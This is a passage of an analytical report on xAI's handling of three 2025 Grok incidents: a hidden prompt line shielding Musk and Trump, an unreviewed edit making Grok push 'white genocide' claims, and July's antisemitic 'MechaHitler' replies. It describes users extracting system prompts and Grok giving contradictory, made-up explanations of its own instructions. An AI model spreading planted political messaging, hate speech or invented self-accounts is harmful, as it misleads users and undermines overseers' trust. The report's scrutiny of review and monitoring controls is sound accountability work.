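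The most important denial was "Elon was not involved at any point." Users suspected that Musk had ordered Grok to stop criticising him, and he was then also working for the US government, leading its cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency. According to VentureBeat, Walls suggested that Musk's government role might raise questions under the First Amendment, which bars the government from restricting speech.

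Outsiders could not test the denial because xAI released no log or message showing who had asked for what. The denial is still believable. Employees could have known without being told that Musk would dislike the answers, and a crude sentence naming him and Trump, in a prompt that users were already reading, looks more like one person's haste than a planned cover-up. Mowshowitz thought that Musk or another leader might have demanded an immediate fix, but he offered no evidence beyond Musk's management style. Even if Musk gave no order, it is unclear how much his known wishes influenced the person who wrote the line.

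### An open prompt with an instruction to hide it

Finally, Babuschkin argued that "the system is working as it should", since users had seen the bad line and xAI had removed it. He wrote that the company did not protect its prompts because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do.

The Decoder noted, however, that the same system prompt contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin answered that the instruction was meant to stop Grok from bringing up its guidelines in ordinary conversations, which would annoy people. Mowshowitz partly accepted this but thought xAI could have told Grok to discuss the guidelines only when a user asked.

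Babuschkin's answer fits how Grok behaved, since users got the prompt by asking for it and xAI did not try very hard to stop them. Calling this "open" is still generous, because xAI was tolerating leaks of a text it could have published, and readers had to rely on the chatbot's copy. xAI began publishing its prompts only after the second incident, in May. The other route, Grok's displayed reasoning, was also less dependable than it looked, because Musk had said that xAI would withhold some of it to stop competitors from copying the model. Willison (2025) noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that by July, Babuschkin's post about not protecting prompts was no longer on X.

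Visibility is a useful detective control. At xAI, outsiders found the exact sentence responsible, and the company removed it the same day. Outsiders had far less information in the Bing tests in India. The Independent's *Elon Musk's Grok AI was specifically instructed not to say he spread* contrasted xAI with more closed AI companies, and even Mowshowitz gave xAI "serious props" for admitting the change and reversing it quickly when it could have tried to deny that anything had happened.

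But customers found the problem on a Sunday. They noticed it because it concerned Musk, and many of them enjoyed using his own chatbot to provoke him. A line about an obscure company or a minor politician might have gone unnoticed for months. Babuschkin's claim that the system was working is true only if the system was meant to rely on the public to catch bad changes after release, rather than on xAI to catch them beforehand.

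### How people took the explanation

In his question about changes without review, Benjamin De Kraker treated Babuschkin's excuse as an admission. As a former xAI engineer, he was better placed than most to know what was normal there, but his post was sarcastic and did not describe the company's procedures. Another X user, Chet Long, replied that of course employees could not make such changes, and that Babuschkin was attempting damage control and failing.

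If De Kraker's suspicion was right, xAI had nothing effective to stop unapproved changes to the system prompt of its main product. If Long was right, xAI did have a barrier, someone had approved the change, and the company's story that the employee asked nobody was misleading. Babuschkin's remark about the reviewers suggests that a check existed but failed. xAI could have settled the matter by describing its approval process.

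Others objected to how xAI treated the employee. Javi Soto, an engineer at OpenAI, accused management of "throwing an employee under the bus" and called it toxic. Soto was hardly neutral, since he worked for the competitor that Babuschkin had just mentioned, and he posted an email in which he had turned down an xAI recruiter. Babuschkin had not named the employee, said that xAI would not dismiss them and wrote that "we love everyone on the team". Still, colleagues could probably identify the employee by previous employer and recent arrival. The employee could hardly give a different account in public while still working at xAI.

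The reactions are consistent with Moisio and colleagues' finding that blaming a regular employee can backfire. A handful of posts on X, several from people who already disliked Musk, can't show how the wider public reacted, but the defence did prompt questions about review that a plain apology might have avoided.

### The answers in April

On 13 April 2025 The Decoder reported that Grok's answers had changed again. When asked who spread the most misinformation on X, it no longer named Musk or Trump and said that identifying a single biggest spreader was difficult and inconclusive. Both Grok 2 and Grok 3 gave this answer, even when the reporter rephrased the question or asked follow-ups. Grok also questioned the definition of misinformation, in terms similar to Musk's, and said that the threat from climate change "depends on perspective and priorities". ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were more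 direct on climate change and on Trump's treatment of democratic institutions. Grok still criticized Trump, however, saying that his rhetoric on Ukraine risked "legitimizing disinformation".

The Decoder's later article *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) described Grok's answers as having "remained softened" after xAI removed the February line. That is a little misleading, because Al-Sibai and Jones both got Musk's name after the removal. The softening must have come from a new change between early March and mid-April, so the February employee's edit can't explain it.

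According to The Decoder, xAI said that the prompt had stayed the same. If that is true, something else altered the answers. The Decoder suggested further training of the model or an adjustment to its word probabilities, and took the consistency of the answers as a sign that xAI had acted on purpose. The consistency is suggestive, and two different models also shifted in the same direction, which points to a shared cause.

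That cause need not have been an order to protect Musk. Both models may have drawn on the same search results, which could have changed, or xAI may have retrained them to be more cautious about accusing any living person. The tests were also one reporter's conversations, published as screenshots without a count of how often each answer came up, and The Decoder had written in February that Grok's answers varied with the wording and with chance. The tests are decent evidence that Grok had become more guarded, but only weak evidence about who wanted that change.

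The tests also show a limit to Babuschkin's defence. Users caught the February change because it was a sentence they could read. If someone at xAI had produced the same effect through training, users would have had no line to screenshot, and xAI would probably not have blamed an employee because it would not have had to explain anything. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for more openness about these other controls.

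## May 2025: xAI's "unauthorized modification" statement

On 12 May 2025, President Trump spoke of a "genocide that's taking place" in South Africa as his administration admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees. According to The Atlantic's *The Day Grok Told Everyone About ‘White Genocide’* (2025), there has never been good evidence of one. Some attacks on white farmers have had racial motives, but violent crime is common in South Africa, and these attacks do not account for a disproportionate share of its murders. Musk, who grew up there, had been posting about an alleged plot against the country's white population since 2023. Grok sometimes contradicted him, and in March it called one of his posts on the subject "inaccurate" and "misleading".

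Grok contradicted Musk again on Tuesday 13 May. Musk had shared a video of a South African road lined with white crosses, with the comment "So many crosses". The person who first posted the video claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. When X users asked whether this was true, Grok answered that the crosses belonged to the Witkruis Monument and represented murdered farmers of any race, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*.

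At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, according to xAI's later account, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on X. For several hours that day, Grok brought up "white genocide" in replies to people who had asked about something else. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) reports that one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name and got a short answer followed by a long passage on South Africa. The same thing happened to a baseball podcast that asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), and to someone who had posted a video of a small pig. CNBC found that when users complained that the answers were off topic, Grok apologised and then returned to the subject.

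Many of the replies called the claim "highly debated" or mentioned that courts had rejected it, so Grok changed the subject much more consistently than it agreed with Musk.

By Wednesday afternoon Grok had stopped posting the replies, and most of them had disappeared from X. Deleting false and offensive posts is defensible, but xAI owned X by then, so it controlled the record of the replies it had to explain. It did not release copies of them or say how many there were. Reporters had to rely on screenshots, some of which they could not verify.

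xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Its statement finally appeared on X on the night of Thursday 15 May. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) carries a time stamp equivalent to 9:50 that evening in California.

### The statement, sentence by sentence

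The company account posted the statement unsigned, and VentureBeat reproduced it in full. The statement opens by describing an "incident" involving "our Grok response bot on X". That bot is only part of Grok, and xAI's GitHub page lists separate prompts for it and for the chat assistant. xAI did not say whether the same person could also have changed the chat assistant's prompt.

xAI wrote that "an unauthorized modification was made to the Grok response bot's prompt" at "approximately 3:15 AM PST". (California was on daylight time in May, and reporters took "PST" to mean local time.) A company that can time an edit this closely presumably has a log, and a log that records when a change was made usually records which account made it. So xAI probably knew whose account it was when it posted the statement, but the sentence doesn't identify anyone. Gizmodo noticed the omission and observed that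 this was not the language one would expect if an employee had made the change.

xAI went on to write that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". It did not name the topic. The wording rules out a slip of the keyboard, since somebody wanted Grok to give a particular answer. The accident, if there was one, was that the answer turned up under videos of pigs.

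xAI said the change "violated xAI's internal policies and core values" but quoted no policy. The change may have broken a rule that prompt changes need review, or a rule against writing political positions into the prompt. If it broke only a review rule, the same line might have been acceptable with a reviewer's approval. The appeal to values repeats Babuschkin's February defence, and no outsider can check it.

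xAI said it had conducted "a thorough investigation", which it completed less than two days after the edit. That is enough time to find out which account changed a file, but rather short for finding out why or whether anyone had asked for the change. xAI published no findings on either question.

### Three promises and the controls they imply

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub from then on, where the public could comment on every change. This supplies a detective control that xAI had lacked, a dependable way for outsiders to read the prompt. In February users had to coax the text out of the chatbot. GitHub also keeps old versions, so anyone can compare this week's prompt with last week's.

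But publishing the prompts, as xAI promised, would not necessarily have exposed the May edit. The file on GitHub is a copy, and someone who evades review to change the live prompt is unlikely to update the copy too. Publication would reveal the change only if the live service drew its prompt from the public file or somebody regularly compared the two. xAI did not say that either was the case. It also did not offer to publish changes before they took effect, so the public could at best review instructions that Grok was already following.

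xAI's admission that someone had "circumvented" its code review came with a promise of "additional checks and measures" so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". The missing control here is enforcement. "Can't" suggests a technical barrier that stops the change, whereas "checks and measures" could mean almost anything, including a sterner memo.

In February, by Babuschkin's account, code reviewers missed the offending line, whereas in May nobody reviewed the line at all. Teaching reviewers to read prompts more carefully after the first incident would therefore not have prevented the second. Still, February had shown xAI that a single sentence in the prompt could embarrass it worldwide, which was a good reason to check every way such a sentence could be added.

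Finally, xAI said it was setting up a round-the-clock monitoring team to handle bad answers "not caught by automated systems". This implies that no such team was on duty at 3:15 in the morning, and that any automated systems already in place missed the problem, which users noticed, as they had in February. The problem seems unusually easy to detect, because the bot was repeating a strange phrase in public, to large numbers of people, under unrelated posts. A simple check for sudden increases in a phrase would probably have raised an alarm.

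xAI didn't promise staged release, and it said nothing about how many people could edit the live prompt, or whether the new checks would apply to administrators and to Musk.

### What xAI left out

xAI withheld the identity of the person, including their role and level of access. It also withheld the text they had added and the way they had got around the review. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it did not say what had happened to the staff involved either.

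It was reasonable for xAI to withhold the name of the person responsible, and to withhold the method for a while, since describing a vulnerability before fixing it invites others to use it. But xAI had just promised to publish all its prompts, so it couldn't easily argue that one deleted sentence was too sensitive to show. Publishing the sentence would have answered the most basic question about the incident, what somebody had told Grok to do. It would also have let readers judge whether its author wanted propaganda, a correction to the answer about the crosses, or a joke at Musk's expense.

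In February, Babuschkin had said much more about the person involved, and critics had accused him of scapegoating a colleague. The May statement was more formal and avoided that criticism because it gave almost no details about the person.

xAI's statement never says that an employee made the change. It comes closest in its promise about what "xAI employees" will no longer be able to do. Futurism's *Grok AI Went Off the Rails After Someone Tampered With Its Code* (2025) uses "a mysterious rogue employee" as a paraphrase, and Raw Story's *'Too tidy': Skeptics poke holes in Elon Musk company's explanation* puts "rogue employee" in quotation marks as though xAI had written it. xAI thus got any benefit of blaming a lone employee without making a claim that anyone could later prove false.

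### Who made the change

Most people understood xAI to mean that one employee had acted alone. The promise about employees and, to a degree, the clumsiness of the edit support this reading. According to Platformer, two computer scientists told 404 Media that changing the system prompt is what you would do if you wanted to alter a bot's output very quickly and did not care about the effect on everything else. More careful methods exist, such as the one Anthropic used in 2024 to make a version of its Claude model constantly bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. It found and amplified the parts of the network that represented the bridge.

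A clumsy change could have come from a lone employee in a hurry or from a team rushing to satisfy an impatient boss. No motive is known for a lone employee. VentureBeat listed a political stunt, a disgruntled worker making a statement and a failed experiment as possibilities, but could not choose among them. A disgruntled worker might have wanted to make Musk look ridiculous, but the only evidence for this is that he did look ridiculous.

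A second possibility is that staff wanted to please Musk. Gizmodo called it "entirely possible" that some workers had watched Grok fact-check their boss and wanted to tilt it in his favour. This would resemble the February incident. It would also explain the timing well, because the change came the morning after the exchange about the crosses. Nobody would have had to do anything very unusual, since developers often patch prompts. Platformer mentions that Drew Breunig, who reviewed Claude's 17,000-word system prompt, found many "hotfixes", text added to deal with problems that had appeared after release.

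The evidence for it is still circumstantial. Reporters found no message, log or witness in May. The timing could also be explained by the refugees' arrival that Monday, which gave anyone with strong opinions about South Africa a reason to be thinking about it.

Gizmodo guessed that the person was Musk. He had the motive, and he had said that he was removing the "woke mind virus" from Grok. He had also intervened personally before. In 2023, as Platformer first reported, he flew to Twitter's headquarters to demand changes to its algorithm after a Super Bowl post by President Biden drew 29 million views and his own drew 9 million. The change to Grok was made at 3:15 am in California, but Musk was travelling in the Middle East with Trump, and it was 1:15 pm in Qatar. The time difference answers the objection that he would have been asleep, but it doesn't show that he changed the prompt, and he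 could have given an order hours earlier. Gizmodo conceded, "we don't have proof that Musk was involved."

One argument against Musk's involvement is that the owner of a company doesn't need to evade its code review. Grok gave this argument when Marlow Stern of Rolling Stone asked whether the rogue employee was Musk. It is a decent argument, but it isn't conclusive. An owner in a hurry might message an engineer directly, the engineer might skip the review because the request came from the top, and the company might decide the next day, amid public ridicule, that the change had been unauthorized. The word "circumvented" would then be accurate, but the statement as a whole would be badly misleading.

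In February Babuschkin had said that Musk was not involved at any point. The May statement, xAI's one formal account of the incident, does not deny the most damaging theory, that Musk was involved. The omission does not count for much, since xAI may have preferred not to print its owner's name beside the words "white genocide". Musk had not commented when Platformer published, though he did post about the treatment of Afrikaners on Thursday morning.

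None of the three accounts is proven. The account in which staff were trying to please Musk needs the fewest extra assumptions, because xAI gave that explanation for the previous incident. The log could show whose account made the edit, but not who, if anyone, had asked for it.

How well the promised fix would work depends heavily on which account is true. An enforced second approval would probably have stopped an employee acting alone, or at least made a colleague share the responsibility. It would do much less to stop Musk, since the approver works for him too.

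### Grok as a witness

Much of the early coverage relied on what Grok said about itself, and Grok gave several incompatible explanations. According to User Mag, it told one user that its training data, a "massive stew of public info", was to blame and that this was "not a Musk conspiracy". It denied to CNBC that someone had programmed it to promote the claim. It told other users that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI", as Nolan and Smith (2025) reported on Thursday morning in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*. After xAI's statement, Grok wrote that "some rogue employee at xAI tweaked my prompts without permission".

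Grok's replies could be used to support many different theories. A chatbot does not remember who edited its prompt. It generates a plausible answer from the text available to it, which for Grok includes posts on X and news stories. Landymore, in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*, noted that Grok was citing users' posts and media reports as evidence that someone had tampered with it. When Grok later blamed a rogue employee, it was most likely repeating what people were already saying about xAI's statement, so that reply should not be treated as independent confirmation.

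Some of Grok's remarks deserve slightly more weight because a leading question can't have produced them. Before xAI had explained anything, a few of Grok's stray replies mentioned, without anyone asking, that it had instructions to accept "white genocide" as real. These replies are reasonable evidence that an instruction existed, which xAI then confirmed, but they don't show who wrote it.

The best-known version of the instruction came from Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, who got Grok to print what it described as the "verbatim" text from its prompt. This text told Grok to accept the narrative as real, acknowledge that the issue was complex, and make sure that this view appeared in its answers "even if the query is unrelated". The wording matches Grok's behaviour almost perfectly, including its remarks about debate, but this is weak evidence that the text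 is authentic. Grok's odd replies were already widespread on X when she asked, and a model trying to guess the instruction behind them would probably write something very similar. Tufekci herself warned that Grok might have made it up.

The February prompt was better evidence because several users had extracted the same sentence and Babuschkin had confirmed it. xAI never confirmed Tufekci's text.

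Colin Fraser, a data scientist who worked on trust and safety at Meta, thought that the wording was not genuine but that it described roughly what had happened. He suggested that someone had instead told a separate program to emphasise South Africa, and that this program searches the web and X and passes Grok a "Post Analysis" that users never see. He based this on several replies in which Grok mentioned such an analysis, so he too was relying on Grok's own output, though this detail seems unlikely to have been made up.

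If Fraser was right, publishing Grok's main prompt would not have revealed the change. xAI's statement neither confirms nor excludes his theory, because "the Grok response bot's prompt" could refer to either text. It does rule out other explanations that The Atlantic had earlier considered plausible, such as extra training data on South Africa or the influence of racist posts on X. Even without the statement, a prompt change would be believable, because the behaviour started suddenly and ended within hours.

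### The Holocaust replies

Within days Grok caused a second scandal, for which xAI could reuse its explanation of the first. When a user asked how many Jews the Nazis had killed, Grok answered that "mainstream sources" gave a figure of about six million but that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence", saying that people can manipulate numbers for political ends. It also condemned the genocide. Futurism (2025) pointed out that the claim about evidence was false, since the Nazis kept detailed records and Germany has preserved them. The Independent noted that the US State Department counts gross minimisation of the number of victims as Holocaust denial.

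Asked about this, Grok again gave more than one explanation. In one reply, it described its answer as "nuanced, not skeptical". In another, it blamed a 14 May "programming error", saying that an unauthorized change had led it to question mainstream narratives and that xAI had attributed this to "a rogue employee's action". Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) quotes a similar reply, which added that the change "was corrected by May 15".

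Several reports treated these replies as the company's position. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article in the newsletter of the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reported that xAI had attributed the Holocaust answer to the earlier change. However, The Decoder wrote on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. The Decoder is more likely to be right, because the quotations in Futurism, The Independent and Mediaite all come from the chatbot.

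The unauthorized change could have caused the Holocaust reply. The text that users had extracted reportedly also told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives in general, and The Decoder suggested that Grok might have applied this to the Holocaust without anyone intending it. But the dates complicate this explanation. Grok had stopped talking about South Africa on 14 May, while The Decoder placed the Holocaust reply on 15 May and Futurism placed it over the following weekend. If xAI had removed the whole change by then, it can't have caused a later answer. Either part of the change survived, or the scepticism came from somewhere else, perhaps from instructions or training that xAI had fully authorised. The second would be worse for the company, because Grok's ordinary settings could then produce Holocaust denial. By 21 May Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream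 academic sources, which shows that something had changed again but not what caused the earlier reply.

An unexplained edit is easy to blame for any odd behaviour that follows it, and the less a company publishes about the edit, the more the edit can seem to explain. If xAI had released the deleted text, readers could have quickly checked whether it mentioned mainstream sources.

### How people took it

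Before xAI gave its explanation, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, mocked the idea that it would be candid. "I'm sure xAI will provide a full and transparent explanation soon," he posted, and then parodied Grok's comments on South Africa. His skepticism was unsurprising given OpenAI's feud with Musk.

Gizmodo rejected the statement most plainly, guessing that Musk was behind the change. In a passage quoted by Raw Story, Slate's Nitish Pahwa found the explanation "a little too tidy", given Musk's history of similar rhetoric. Pahwa also made a stronger argument, which holds even if xAI was telling the truth. He wrote that if one anonymous staff member could push the chatbot into extremism "without oversight or detection", this only raised more questions about how xAI operated. In the opening of his article, reproduced in AllSides' *Musk Built the MAGA Chatbot of His Dreams* (2025),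 he marvels that a company with $100 million in revenue the year before was worth $80 billion. A company with that much money could easily have afforded to require one approval for such changes.

Renée DiResta, who studies propaganda, doubted xAI's explanation but did not commit to another. DiResta (2025), *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, takes its title from a comedy sketch in which a man in a hot-dog costume joins the search for the driver of a crashed hot-dog-shaped car. She noted that this was the second supposed "lone wolf move" at xAI. She said publishing the prompts might be a good thing, or might be "transparency theater" that would end as soon as it embarrassed Musk. She also wanted companies to disclose when they manually adjust a model in response to the news or an executive's decision, which would cover methods that a published prompt leaves out.

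DiResta compared xAI with Google, whose Gemini image generator had drawn Black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazi soldiers in early 2024. Musk accused Google at the time of "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming". The senior vice president in charge of Gemini paused the feature, explained what had gone wrong and apologised. No executive signed xAI's May 2025 statement, which contains no apology.

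Many others believed, or at least did not dispute, that someone at xAI had broken the rules, and they criticized the company for it. The article from DeepLearning.AI accepted that an employee had evaded code review and concluded that AI developers need strict protocols for updates and for testing the results. A Bloomberg report republished by the South African site TechCentral linked Grok's replies to worries about a lack of oversight and control over chatbots. In *Grok’s ‘white genocide’ modification is a wake-up call for India’s regulators*, Pradeep found the explanation itself alarming because it showed how easily a chatbot could influence what people believe. *Grok’s ‘White Genocide’ Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*, written by computer scientists and published by Talking Points Memo, treated the incident as an example of the same danger. The Atlantic called it "cold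 comfort" if Musk was not involved, because he or someone else at xAI could still alter the model without telling anyone how.

Hardly anyone writing under their own name took the statement as a full excuse. The closest to that view is the "right narrative" that Improve the News' *xAI* sets out beside a "left" one, without attributing it to anyone. According to this narrative, the relationship between automation and human engineering is complicated and still developing, Grok went "a little off the rails", and xAI was transparent about correcting the error, whatever its bitter rivals might claim. DeepLearning.AI's writers, after drawing their lesson about strict protocols, also gave xAI credit, but for publishing the prompts, which they called a helpful step.

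These reactions are roughly what one would expect from Antonetti and Baghi's experiments on blame, since xAI provided no independent confirmation and no details about the person responsible. The sample is skewed, though, because journalists and researchers wrote nearly all of the reactions, and X users who were satisfied with the explanation had little reason to write an article about it.

Casey Newton of Platformer, who discloses that his partner works at Anthropic, another competitor, took a middle position. He accepted that a prompt change had caused the replies, called the publication of prompts "a welcome step forward, if the company sticks with it", and described the monitoring team as a rare investment by Musk in trust and safety. But he also wrote that he didn't know why anyone would trust Grok after the past day. The same issue of Platformer noted that xAI had missed its own deadline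 for a finished AI safety framework, which it had promised in February. Futurism observed that no regulation required xAI to keep its new promises.

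## July 2025 and after: xAI blames old code, and outsiders check its promises

Less than eight weeks after xAI promised to control changes to Grok's prompt, the chatbot caused a worse scandal. On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". On 8 July Grok's account on X posted antisemitic replies for hours. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes its reply to a user who asked it to identify a woman in a screenshot. Grok gave her name as Cindy Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and added "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." Elsewhere it recommended Hitler to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over Grok's remarks about Polish politicians,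 and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan.

xAI switched off Grok's replies on X that day. Late on Friday 11 July the Grok account published a long explanation from the xAI team, which blamed neither an employee nor an unauthorized change.

### The account of old code

xAI apologised "deeply", which it had not done in May. It gave the root cause as "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot" and called this "independent of the underlying language model", according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and brought back a set of "deprecated instructions" on how Grok should interpret users' posts. It was live for 16 hours, which puts the end at about 3 p.m. on 8 July.

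"Upstream" here refers to the software that prepares the text the model receives. When somebody tags Grok in a post, this software collects the post and the thread around it, attaches standing instructions and sends everything to the model, which writes the reply. Deprecated code is code that programmers have left in place but no longer want anyone to use. By xAI's account, then, an update made this software attach old instructions that the company had meant to retire, and the model followed them.

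xAI staff traced the bad answers to particular lines of the prompt using "ablations", in which they removed parts of the prompt and checked whether the bad answers stopped. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the three lines that xAI blamed. One instructed Grok to tell it like it is and not to be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others instructed it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok ignore its values to be engaging and reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

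This is a much better explanation than the one in May. xAI gave a mechanism, a duration and some of the offending text, which it had withheld then. It also said it had removed the old code, reorganised the whole system and published the new prompt, the kind of repair James Reason recommended.

But xAI's explanation did not blame a person. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* carries a TechCrunch report that quotes xAI as attributing the instructions to an "unintended action". xAI did not say whose action it was or who had approved the update. In February it had blamed a new employee, and in May somebody who had evaded review. Because xAI now blamed code, nobody could accuse it of scapegoating a colleague or ask whether the culprit had been following orders.

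Blaming old code also let xAI avoid saying whether colleagues had reviewed the update. If they had, they approved a change that led Grok to praise Hitler by the next day, and if they hadn't, xAI broke its May promise within two months.

A reviewer could have approved such an update in good faith, because review tools normally show only the lines that have changed. In the earlier example of the chatbot and the banks, suppose that the engineer edits the program that assembles the prompt, and the program then picks up a file of instructions that the company abandoned a year ago. The reviewer sees the few altered lines of code but not the contents of the old file, which hasn't changed. xAI did not say whether something like this happened. If it did, the remedy is fairly easy, since software can assemble the complete prompt before and after every update and show the reviewer any difference.

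### The controls xAI had promised

Publishing Grok's prompts was the promise that outsiders could check most easily, but it did not help. Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about political correctness that xAI had blamed and did not find it, so the public could not have objected to it in advance. He noted that xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, called this process "clearly not adequate for the job", and recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. The missing line also lends some support to Colin Fraser's suggestion in May that Grok takes instructions from texts other than its main prompt.

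xAI's promise that employees could not "modify the prompt without review" may not have covered this case if the company applied it only to the file containing the prompt. Changing the surrounding software can alter what the model reads just as much. xAI had some warning of this, because by Babuschkin's account the February line was also part of a larger update.

Round-the-clock monitoring, which xAI had promised, should have stopped the bad replies quickly. xAI wrote that it observed them on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. Even if staff noticed them only at noon, the bot stayed on for another three hours. Members of Congress later wrote that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, which should have been as easy to detect as the repetition in May. Perhaps the monitoring team did not yet exist, or had no authority to turn Grok off. Staged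 release, which xAI had not promised, would also have limited the damage.

On the night of 8 July, the Grok account announced that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The announcement implies that xAI had no effective way to block hate speech before Grok posted it until then.

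### The line xAI had published

The weekend before the scandal, xAI had openly added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the changes also told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on 8 July, which suggests that someone there suspected it had contributed to the scandal.

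This line is not one of the three that xAI eventually blamed, although it closely resembles the first of them. xAI had deliberately told Grok something very similar to that old line a day or two before the old code came back, so calling it "deprecated" wrongly suggests that xAI had given up telling Grok to offend the politically correct.

xAI still has a reasonable case. The published line was already live before the update at 11 p.m. on 7 July, and the notorious replies came on the 8th. xAI also restored a prompt allowing politically incorrect answers on 15 July, which would have been reckless if its own staff thought that permission had caused the disaster. Grok's later scandals took other forms.

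The old and new lines could also have been fairly harmless separately but caused the replies together. To test this, xAI would need to give the same posts to four versions of Grok: one with only the published line, one with only the old lines, one with both and one with neither. If the praise of Hitler appeared mainly in the version with both, the explanation would include a recent, approved decision as well as old code. xAI's ablations may have included this comparison, but its public account listed only the lines it held responsible, without test results. Outsiders cannot easily run the experiment because they have only three quoted lines, not the complete set of old instructions.

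### Musk's competing explanations

Musk had already given a different explanation for the replies. In a 9 July post quoted by PolitiFact, he wrote that Grok obeyed users too readily and was so eager to please that they could manipulate it. This puts much of the blame on users. The historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that people had simply manipulated Grok into the posts, and the Steinberg exchange supports him, since by Maginative's account the user had only asked who was in a picture. Engadget also noted that some of the Nazi references came without prompting. An article on the Yale Journal on Regulation's website treats Musk's remark as a concession, because a company that knows its chatbot is too compliant can foresee that people will abuse it.

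On 12 July, within a day of xAI saying that the problem was independent of the model, Musk blamed the model. He wrote that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" and promised that the next foundation model would be much better. The foundation model is the large model that xAI trains before tuning it into a chatbot.

The two explanations can be combined. In Reason's terms, the update would be the active failure, and a model trained on a great deal of extremist text would be the latent condition. Telling a chatbot to be blunt, chatty and sensitive to a thread's tone should not make it express admiration for Hitler unless the model is already prone to it. On this account, the claim that the problem was "independent of the underlying language model" is too strong, and the update isn't really a root cause, because removing it would not prevent similar failures.

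Musk also wrote in his post that he had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt". He may have been testing drafts or telling engineers what to try, so the post doesn't show that he edited the live version. But xAI's owner was personally working on Grok's instructions four days after the scandal, and the company had not said whether May's new checks applied to him.

According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI called the July failure an isolated incident. This was the third time in under five months that the company had blamed an embarrassment on a change to Grok's instructions.

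xAI explained a separate fault in its new model, Grok 4, more convincingly a few days later. Willison (2025) reproduces its statement of 15 July. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found a joke about MechaHitler. When users asked for its opinion, it reasoned that it was xAI's product and looked up what Musk or the company had said. Press reports had described the searches for Musk's views before xAI published its apology for the 8 July posts, which did not mention them. xAI now admitted the problem and published new lines telling Grok that its answers "must stem from your independent analysis". Willison could read the edits themselves, which is how the arrangement was supposed to work.

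### Congress asks which checks xAI had added

On 21 July, a bipartisan group of 14 senators and two House members wrote to Musk about Grok's antisemitism. In the letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025), they asked what tests xAI ran before updating Grok, and whether it had followed a different process for the changes of 14 May and 4 July. They also reminded Musk that xAI had promised extra controls on the prompt after its "unauthorized modification", and asked "What checks and measures did xAI enact?" They requested written answers by 11 August.

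That last question was the most useful one anyone asked xAI that summer. A truthful answer would have shown whether it now had software that blocked unreviewed changes or only a stricter rule, and whether either applied to the program that assembled the prompt. The question about the 4 July update was also well chosen, because Musk had announced it himself and could hardly call it unauthorized.

The one mistake in the lawmakers' July letter to Grok's owner was the claim that xAI had blamed the May reply about the Holocaust on an unauthorized modification. That connection came from Grok's guess about its own behaviour, and the company's statement had not made it.

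Unlike a subpoena, a letter from members of Congress does not oblige a company to reply, and any reply can be private. xAI had an obvious chance to answer publicly in the new risk management framework it issued nine days after the deadline, but it did not explain the checks there.

### Testing the changes xAI had approved

In September 2025 the New York Times published another check on xAI's conduct, an analysis that used Grok's published prompts to re-create earlier versions of the chatbot. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and sent them to Grok through its API, the connection that lets programmers use a model directly. Each time, they attached a system prompt that xAI had used on a particular date. They asked the questions repeatedly,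 according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, and analysed thousands of responses, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025). The repetition matters because a chatbot's answer to the same question varies by chance.

One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent in America since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". In June a user on X complained that Grok had called right-wing violence deadlier, a claim several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. With the 6 July prompt, which encouraged politically incorrect claims, Grok answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents".

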